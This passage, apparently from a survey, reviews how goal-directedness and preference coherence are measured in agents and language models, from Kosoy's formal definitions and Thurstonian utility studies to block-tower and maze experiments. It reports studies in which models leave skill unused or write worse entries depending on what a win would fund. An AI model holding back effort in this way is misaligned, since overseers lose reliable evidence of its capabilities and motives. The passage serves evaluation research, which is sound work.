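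These results show that the method works as intended on a few hand-picked trajectories. The agents also had an advantage over the devices, because the agent model includes a solution to the whole maze while a device responds to only one cell. Orseau and colleagues suggest checking how well the method's verdicts match human judgements.

### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, combines optimisation in bits with a charge for the goal. *PreDCA*, an explanation of one of her proposals for aligning AI, gives this formula for how well a program G pursues a utility function U:

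g(G | U) = −log Pr π∈ξ [U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*)]

Here ⌈G⌉ is the program's source code, G\* is the policy it follows, and π is a policy drawn at random from a distribution ξ. With base-2 logarithms, g is 10 if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G. The post originally had the inequality reversed, because Kosoy works with losses, where lower is better. A reader noticed that this would have given good agents low scores.

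To infer which utility function a program has, the proposal weights each candidate in proportion to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr π∈ξ [U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*)]

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The logarithm of this weight is g(G | U) − K(U), the difficulty of doing this well minus the complexity of the goal. If one policy in a billion gets to state 37 as quickly as the robot, and the goal's complexity is 7 bits, the result is about 30 − 7 = 23. By contrast, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses the utility function that best predicts the behaviour, with no penalty for its complexity.

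*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives a related definition that scores a policy without naming a goal in advance:

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π, so the first term is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π. M is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and it determines which environments the agent considers likely. The second term is the penalty for the complexity of the goal and beliefs together. The penalty needs to include beliefs because otherwise an investigator could explain any policy by saying that the agent expects disaster if it does anything else.

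Since π does as well as itself, its score can't be much higher than K(π). Kosoy interprets the score as roughly how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to its agency. She conjectures that most randomly generated policies score low, which is what an investigator would want.

In this version, the 100-bit planner with the 7-bit goal is itself a program that does as well as the robot, so for this goal the first term can't exceed about 107 and the score can't exceed about 100. A shorter planner would lower that limit, even though it made the goal explanation more convincing in the earlier test. Kosoy accepts that ignoring running time makes this version a toy model, and she would also penalize computation. A short planner that needs years to run would then get a large penalty, and a trained policy that did as well but ran quickly could score well.

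Orseau and his co-authors run into the same difficulty. If a device can be any program, it can be a planner with a goal attached, so the agent explanation can never be shorter than the device explanation by more than a fixed amount. They suggest penalizing devices for running time, but agents still get no penalty for planning, so nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for a goal. That may work in practice, but the factor of two seems arbitrary.

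### What the prices depend on

The length of a description depends on the language, as with Shah's agent that picks actions beginning with A. But between two general-purpose programming languages, lengths differ by at most the length of a translator, which is the same whatever is being described. Similarly, Kosoy's score changes by at most a constant when the universal computer is changed. If the translator takes 500 bits, though, this guarantee is useless for a 200-bit policy. An investigator should fix the language before seeing the behaviour and prefer long records, where a constant matters less.

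Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, because there is no general way to tell whether a shorter program, left running long enough, would produce the same output. Compressing the data gives an upper limit, but someone may later find a shorter mechanical description and reverse the conclusion. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems either, and he treats the exact measure as a standard for judging approximations. The gridworld experiments avoid the problem by allowing only four goals and one simple family of devices.

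A thermostat has a very simple goal, yet few people would call it much of an agent. To be evidence of agency, a goal has to be shorter than a mechanical description of the system, as well as shorter than a list of what the system does. A thermostat's mechanical description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as short as its goal, "keep the room near the set temperature", so it is a borderline case. Orseau and his co-authors contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers, while the goal description, "it wants to win", is short.

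The same reply applies to short programs that behave aimlessly. "Always twitch" is shorter than any goal with a planner, so the twitching robot counts as a device. Under Kosoy's definition it scores low because K(π) is low. A harder case is a program that expands a 30-bit number into 100 random-looking actions. Its behaviour has a short description, but an investigator would probably never find it. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the policy has no short description, but would still be right that no simple goal explains it.

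Human goals may take a lot of information to state. Suppose someone's values take a million bits, and knowing them saves 2 bits per decision. The goal explanation then becomes the shorter one only after 500,000 decisions, and with any shorter record the person would look like a device or a collection of habits. Enough data would solve this problem in theory, but an investigator who has only a few hundred choices shouldn't take a failed test as evidence that the agent has no goals.

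Some people doubt that humans have utility functions. Kosoy replies that the sun has no exact centre of mass either, since it isn't clear which particles belong to it, yet astronomers use the idea successfully. She also thinks it makes little sense to ask whether an AI is aligned with people unless we treat them, at least approximately, as having values. That is a reason to use the model for such questions, but we can only tell from a particular person's behaviour whether it describes them well.

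Even when the goal explanation is clearly the better one, the goal itself may remain uncertain. Kosoy remarks that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, but she hopes that the utility functions of highly agentic policies are much less ambiguous. Her first conjecture to that effect, about agents with unlimited computing power, was false as stated, though other versions might be true.

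## Testing the preferences that language models state

An investigator can ask a language model which of two outcomes it would prefer, instead of examining the model's whole policy. The answers are stated preferences, because the model doesn't receive what it picks. An investigator can collect thousands of them, but they may have little to do with how the model acts.

### From questions to utilities

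Most studies follow roughly these steps:

1. The investigator writes a list of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty.
2. They show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and tell it to reply with one letter.
3. They repeat the question with the outcomes swapped, with other wordings, and several times over.
4. They fit a utility to each outcome using most of the answers, then use the utilities to predict the rest.
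5. They add lotteries to the list and check whether the model ranks them as the utilities of their prizes suggest.
6. They compare the scores with those of a random chooser.

An agent that chooses between options by flipping a coin contradicts itself in 25% of sets of three options, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of utilities can predict its held-out answers more than 50% of the time. The same is true of an agent that picks an arbitrary answer to each question and repeats it every time, so stable answers to repeated questions are not enough to show that a model's preferences are coherent.

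A set of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, so researchers usually ask about only some of the pairs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, uses 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts.

To turn the answers into utilities, many studies use a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome has an average utility μ. Whenever the question comes up, the agent adds random noise to each average and picks the outcome with the higher total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the agent picks x over y with probability

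P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z.

Suppose the average utilities are 2 for a car, 1 for a horse and 0 for a kayak, and σ = 1 for all three. The agent picks the car over the horse with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%, and the horse over the kayak equally often. It should pick the car over the kayak with probability Φ(2/√2), or 92%. An investigator who has asked only about the first two pairs can test that prediction by asking about the third. If the agent picks the car over the kayak only 55% of the time, these utilities don't describe its preferences.

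Even an agent that fits the model exactly will sometimes contradict itself. How often depends on how far apart the outcomes are:

| Gap in μ between neighbours | Picks the better of two neighbours | Picks the best over the worst | Single answers about three outcomes form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 76% | 92% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 92% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 98% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

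An investigator who counts every cycle as a contradiction will therefore find more contradictions in a list of similar outcomes than in one that mixes disasters with small gifts. One remedy is to decide in advance how much inconsistency to tolerate. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests rankings of seven moral principles under two standards. The looser standard requires a language model to agree with a single ranking at least half the time on every pair, and the stricter one requires at least 90% agreement on every pair. The agent above meets the looser standard but not the stricter one.

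### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the procedure to 500 outcomes and 23 language models (18 open-source and five proprietary). The outcomes ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid causing global devastation. They asked each question ten times and averaged over both orders of the two outcomes. After each round of answers, they chose new pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

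More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, gave more coherent answers. They were more decisive, and their preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were less likely to form a cycle. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. The utilities fitted to more capable models also predicted held-out choices better.

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice can't violate completeness, and an arbitrary policy is perfectly decisive. They acknowledge that decisive answers might still be randomly arranged. The low rate of preference cycles is better evidence of coherence, since an arbitrary policy would produce far more cycles.

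However, a system that ranked sentences by how pleasant they sounded would also produce few cycles, just as alphabetical order does. The options in a random triad from such a varied list are also usually far apart, and in the table above, a gap of 2 is enough to bring the rate of cycles below 1%.

For lotteries, the test was whether the utility fitted to a lottery matched the average utility of its prizes. If $100 has a utility of 1.2 and nothing has a utility of −0.4, a coin toss between them should have a utility of 0.4. The average error, meaning the gap between the two utilities, shrank as models became more capable. The same happened when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, as with the possible winners of an election. In that case, the correlation between MMLU score and error was about −0.68.

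This test differs from a test of the independence axiom. In the Thurstonian model, the car's utility is one unit above the horse's because the agent picks the car 76% of the time. In the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, such distances come from choices between gambles, and the axioms don't require the two scales to agree. An agent that always made the same choice from the same options could satisfy every axiom, but its choices among sure outcomes would reveal only their order. The shrinking error is therefore informative, because the scales could have disagreed, but a large error wouldn't prove incoherence. An investigator can test independence by scaling down the chances of both prizes by the same factor and checking whether the model's choice changes.

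Step-by-step reasoning may greatly affect the results of such tests. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models made almost perfectly rational choices among gambles when they reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. The experiment counted a choice as rational only if it had the highest expected payout, which is a stricter standard than the axioms.

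Mazeika and his co-authors also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that models use their utilities to guide decisions, though naming a painting is still a stated choice.

### Varying the statements

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They therefore had a language model, Opus 4.6, write three worse and three better versions of each statement they took from the earlier study. This gave each statement seven tiers, for instance from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one.

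A second model, GPT-5.5, checked that the tiers were in a clear order, and 100 ladders remained. The study compared every tier with 30 fixed statements from elsewhere, asking each question ten times with the two statements in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of a ladder's seven tiers beat one fixed statement. A curve passes if it never goes down from one tier to the next.

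On average, 59.5% of curves passed across 16 model configurations. The models could tell which of two tiers was better, picking it in 97.3% of direct comparisons. Tier position also helped predict held-out choices. Given one trial that the ladder statement won and one that it lost, the fitted predictor gave the winning trial the higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the tiers were shuffled.

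Six of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
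| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the score by 17 to 33 percentage points, and the mid-sized model outscored the largest one both with and without reasoning. The authors conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. In other families, Opus and Nemotron gained only a few points from reasoning, and GLM lost almost nine.

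Part of this may come from a weakness in the score, which is called strict monotonicity but lets flat curves pass. A model that always answered "A" would score 100%, because each question appears equally often in both orders and its curve would stay at 50% across every tier. Opus has the highest score in the study, but it also has the flattest curves and the fewest with a significant upward trend. Reasoning lowered the share of curves with such a trend for all six models in the table. It may therefore raise the score partly by producing more curves that stay at 0 or 100%. Counting only the curves that rise somewhere would test this.

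The lowest score was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 with only pre-training. This score was calculated from the model's answer probabilities instead of sampled answers. These probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so the model probably got few passes from flat stretches.

However, the test is strict when neighbouring tiers are nearly tied. If two tiers have true win rates of 50% and 55%, 20 independent trials of each will put them in the wrong order about 32% of the time. The authors set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from sampling, and they report that most individual choices were decisive. But they acknowledge that a model may not distinguish between some neighbouring tiers.

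The paper also reports lower scores for religion and personal freedom than for life and species, and suggests that this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training text. Those categories have only one, three or four ladders each, so the explanation rests on very little data.

The two studies' tests of transitivity mostly measure different things. Both look for cycles, such as preferring A to B, an improved A to A, and B to the improved A. But Mazeika and his co-authors looked in random triads, where the options are usually far apart, while Ajayi and her co-authors looked in triads where two of the options are close together. Ajayi and her co-authors also failed a whole curve if it dipped once. If each of a curve's six steps had an independent 8.3% chance of going down, 59.5% of curves would pass, so a model can get most steps right and still score badly.

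The two studies disagree more directly about scale. The earlier study included models with as few as half a billion parameters and found a clear trend. In the later study, Llama-3.1-8B passed 60.0% of curves, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Perhaps coherence improves until a model understands the questions well and then depends more on how developers train it. Six GPT-5.4 configurations and a few other models are too few to settle whether this explanation is right.

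### Option order and forced answers

Swapping the order of two options sometimes changes which one a model chooses. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered "A" whether $3,000 or a car was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was raised to $10,000, and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. They interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into 50–50 preferences, and the fitted utilities then predict held-out choices much better.

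That improvement doesn't show that the model is indifferent. The model may simply have a bias towards the first option that a strong enough preference can override, and averaging would cancel that bias and improve the fit in the same way. As with the planner's reading programme, the investigator can learn more by making one option slightly better. At $3,100, a model that had been indifferent should take the money in both orders. If it still answers "A" in both, it has either a gap in its preferences or a bias that outweighs $100.

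Forcing a choice can also create a preference that the model would not otherwise express. *Utility Engineering* claims that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with a neutral answer available, and GPT-4o valued the lives equally. Without the neutral answer, it valued lives in some countries above lives in others.

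A neutral answer might be a habit from training, and Mazeika and his co-authors note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. A fairer test would ask the model to choose between saving ten lives in one country and eleven in the other, then swap the numbers. A model that values lives in both countries equally should choose the eleven both times.

The exchange rate also exaggerates small differences. Mazeika and his co-authors fit the utility of N lives in a country as a·ln N + b. Suppose multiplying the number of lives by ten adds only 0.46 to the utility, and one Japanese life has a utility 0.46 higher than one American life. The exchange rate is then ten American lives to one Japanese life. But with σ = 1, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life only 63% of the time.

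GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave similar rankings when tested in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels, and after long extracts of software code. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes most of these variations as changes in the form of the prompt, and studies how the context of use affects a model's preferences. An investigator needs both kinds of check, because a ranking that stays the same despite typing errors may still change when the model has a different job.

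A model's choice between two gambles can also depend on what other options it is offered. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that adds a third gamble, which is worse than both originals in average payoff and risk. If a model picks the first gamble twice as often as the second, it should still do so when the third is present. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom.

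Numerical answers can also be checked for consistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent to paying $10 to swap the second for the first. Ford and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarise faithfully. Because the questions were about someone else's preferences, this result does not show that the models' own preferences conflict.

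### What averaging can hide

An investigator who fits one utility function to a model's answers treats every inconsistency as noise. If they then count a prediction as correct whenever the model picks the predicted outcome more than half the time, a preference of 60 to 40 counts as much as one of 99 to 1. The score can reach 100% even when 40% of the answers to a question go the other way.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise alone could explain inconsistent choices. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from four lists of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. If a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, their test requires it to pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for a single noisy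 ranking to explain, and they remained significant within a single wording and order.

The test assumes that every item has the same amount of noise, but Mazeika and his co-authors let it vary. If the kayak in the earlier example has σ = 3, the Thurstonian probabilities are 76% for the car over the horse, 62% for the horse over the kayak and 74% for the car over the kayak. This breaks the rule, because 74% is less than 76%, even though the choices still come from one set of average utilities. The result therefore doesn't automatically refute the model in *Utility Engineering*.

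Other violations are harder to explain. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit, it usually chose a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. No Thurstonian model with independent noise can produce such a cycle of majority choices, however the noise varies.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. If it uses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B a third of the time each, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability two thirds. The single utility function that best fits these choices gives all three options the same utility, so the model looks indifferent even though it has a strict preference every time it chooses.

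Allowing several rankings often improved predictions of held-out answers. For the runaway-car dilemmas, effectively one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required 4.89. In simulations, however, the method became less reliable at five rankings. The rankings do not necessarily represent values. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people required 4.86 rankings, and the inconsistencies in those answers presumably reflect poor knowledge or changing rules of thumb.

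### Whose preferences the answers express

The preferences a model states can also come from the prompt. To compare models with politicians, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13.

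Researchers can test a method for inferring preferences by telling a model which preferences to have. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 24 character descriptions that specify how much the model should care about its own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment, then compares the inferred preferences with the prescribed ones. If the method works, it should recover the prescribed preferences, but success shows only that the model can follow a description.

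Training can have a similar effect to prompting. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured utilities over 1,000 tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and eleven versions fine-tuned to play different characters. It also trained a simple predictor, called a probe, on the original model's internal activity. In all eleven cases, the probe, when applied to the character's activity, predicted that character's preferences better than the original model's utilities did. This suggests that the characters share some internal mechanisms for evaluating tasks, even though their preferences differ.

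An investigator should test the model with the prompt its users will give it, then repeat the test with other prompts. If the model's preference ranking changes with the role it is prompted to play, the coherence score describes the model only in the role that was tested.

### Economists' tests of GPT models

Some of the earliest claims that language models are coherent came from consumer theory. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 by having it divide budgets between two goods in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than for people in comparable experiments. The paper also used Bronars's random shoppers to check that the test was demanding enough, and it found similar results with other indices, including Houtman and Maks's.

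An agent with the simple habit of spending half its budget on each good can do equally well. It never violates the generalized axiom, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. It also buys less of a good when the price rises, so it would pass the study's further check that GPT responds sensibly to prices. A near-perfect score shows that a consistent rule explains the answers, but the rule may reflect arithmetic more than any desire.

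Later work has confirmed the basic finding but narrowed it. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four language models all scored significantly higher than simulated random choosers. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the original tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. It also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as, for example, a biotechnology expert or an economist made its choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

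*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) extends the index to moral questions by giving models the same survey several times with different but overlapping sets of permitted answers. This method needs no prices. It may also make it harder for a model to pass through a habit such as equal spending, although a model that follows a fixed rule could still pass.

### From stated choices to actions

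Even a stable ranking may not affect anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as competitions and told them what a sponsor would fund if their entry won. The funded outcome was in the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and in the bottom third in the other.

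The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. Three language models judged each pair of entries without knowing what either would fund. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models could have done better work, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to try hard. Entries won 61.2% of the time when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". When winning would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

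This is strong evidence against assuming that a high coherence score reveals what motivates a model. It is weaker evidence that the preferences have no influence. In three of the four groups of outcomes, the sponsor would save lives, so even the less preferred outcome was good. A conscientious human writer might work equally hard for either charity. Quality dropped for harmful causes, which shows that consequences can matter when they are bad enough, although the authors chose those causes because training had probably taught models to avoid them.

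Preferences may show more clearly in other tests. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persist for different lengths of time in a task that leads to a donation, depending on who receives the money. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes models carry out the tasks they choose. For example, a model might choose between a short and a long version of the same task and then have to complete the version it chose. This brings the choice closer to a revealed preference, because the model faces the consequences of its answer. The paper reports that different models share some preferences. Each choice still concerns one task, so an investigator would have to watch the model over many steps to learn whether it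 keeps working towards the same outcome when circumstances change.

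## Testing whether trained agents pursue goals consistently

An agent may fail at a task because it was not pursuing the goal or because it lacked the skill to reach it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness does not distinguish between these explanations, because for a known goal it measures performance. To tell them apart, an investigator can test each skill the task requires separately, work out how well the agent would do if it used those skills fully, and compare that with its actual performance.

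### Skill that goes unused

Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and their co-authors make this comparison in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Their score is

GD = (actual return − random return) / (full-skill return − random return)

where a return is a total reward, averaged over runs. The full-skill return is what the agent would earn by making full use of its skills. A score above 1 means that the investigator underestimated those skills.

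Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 10, 9 and 8 cm tall. A random pair averages 18 cm and the best pair is 19 cm. One model estimates heights well enough for its towers to average 18.9 cm, but they average only 18.45 cm. It gains 0.45 cm over random out of a possible 0.9 cm, so it scores 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. Another model estimates heights so poorly that its towers could average at most 18.45 cm. If they do, it scores 1. The two models build equally tall towers on average, but the first scores lower because it doesn't use all of its skill.

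In the experiments, a model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A model that measures an 8 cm and a 9 cm block once each gets their order wrong about 20% of the time. If it averages four measurements of each, the error rate falls to about 5%.

To find the full-skill return, the researchers had each model estimate one block's height as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each time, a program added errors from this record to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the tower's true height.

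They used the same method for three other tasks. In one, the model only had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced some of its actions with random ones. The last task combined all the earlier tasks, so the model had to measure the blocks first.

The study covered eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks, in March and April 2025. The researchers left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies, so the results may not apply to newer systems.

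Most of the models didn't use their skills fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining gap was small enough to be chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan.

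The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so the length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the gap.

A weakness of the score is that it treats a model's effort on the short task as the limit of its skill. A model that always measures a block once, even when measuring is its only task, would score 1. The score therefore detects a loss of effort between short and long tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they assume short tasks demand less goal-directedness.

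A low score may also mean that the model is pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short, which developers may have trained it to do. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still much worse than its skills allowed.

### Checking actions against an internal map

An agent that takes a wrong turn may still be pursuing its goal but be mistaken about where the goal is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal, Fade Chen and others, looks for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model. The model saw a whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. It attempted each of 300 mazes ten times. The mazes ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from no inner walls to a dense labyrinth.

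About 97% of the agent's moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. The researchers then reflected the mazes, rotated them, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, which suggests the agent wasn't relying on simple habits such as favouring moves to the right.

Objects that looked useful but weren't did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Chance would account for some of those moves, but in mazes with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in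 games.

To test what the model represented internally, the researchers trained classifiers to read its activations and label each square as wall, open space, agent or goal. A small neural network labelled 70% to 75% of squares correctly. On mazes where the network reached 76%, a linear classifier reached only 39%, so the activations contained the information but not in a simple form. The decoded maps were also imprecise, with several squares near the true goal labelled as the goal.

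The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. They concluded that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion needs a stronger comparison. The real maze explained 87% of the moves, more than the decoded map did. Based on the reported averages, the decoded map explains roughly 8% of moves that the real maze doesn't, but fails to explain roughly 13% that the real maze does. Some mistakes would also match a wrong map by chance. In open space, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a map with the goal on the wrong side can make a bad move look sensible.

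The researchers attribute the shortfall to having picked only one square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. But adding any candidates would increase the number somewhat, because more moves count as optimal when there are more possible goals. An investigator could measure this effect by giving the same number of candidates to maps with equally large errors in random directions.

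The model's behaviour is broadly consistent with its activations, which encode roughly where the goal is, and the model mostly moves towards the goal. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

None of this proves that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves. To test that, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a maze where the agent or goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in one layer, at the positions where the classifier had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it outputs a move. Replacing everything the model computes about the maze is close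 to showing it a different maze, so the result reveals little about which internal map guides its choices.

### Preferences that training left open

An agent can also be consistent about goals that nobody trained it to compare. Brown and Young used fitted scores to correctly predict about 90% of their maze agents' held-out preferences. They first trained 12 agents to find one object each, in one of three colours and one of four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent to find one of eight red or black objects, producing 96 more agents with two stages of training. The tests also included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen before.

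An agent choosing noisily or following an arbitrary policy could not have reached that accuracy. The result is also better evidence of goal-directedness than consistent stated preferences would be. A habit such as following alphabetical order can produce a consistent ranking of answers, but these agents also had to find a way to the object through each maze. It is less clear what their goals were. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, so an agent trained on red crosses might be better described as seeking crosses.

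Early training also left traces. Agents went on valuing features of their first object after training on a second, and a feature common to both objects became more valuable while the new feature gained less. Brown and Young explain this with a model of how values change during training. In a stripped-down version, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Everything starts at 0, and training on an object raises its colour and shape equally until they add up to 2:

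| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross | Red cross | Black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| black cross | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

In the third row, the black cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because the agent values crosses, so the value of black has to rise only to 0.5. The agent ends up preferring the red cross, its first goal, and would choose it about 62% of the time. It would be wrong here to assume that the agent wants whatever it last learned to find.

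The full version lets some features gain value faster than others and training on one feature affect another. It uses 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents, including 190 that trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain little of the overall variation. They trained only one agent for each training history, so nobody knows how much two agents with the same history would differ.

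### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Repeated runs of the same agent can show whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. One of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had argued in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. They split a model's error into two parts:

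error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors in every run and 1 if the errors come entirely from variation between runs.

Take a question with four options, of which A is correct. An investigator can write the answer A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. If a model answers A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The squared distance from there to the correct answer is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48, which is bias². The average squared distance from the model's individual answers to its average answer is 0.72, which is the variance. Other patterns of answers give different splits:

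| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 40% |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

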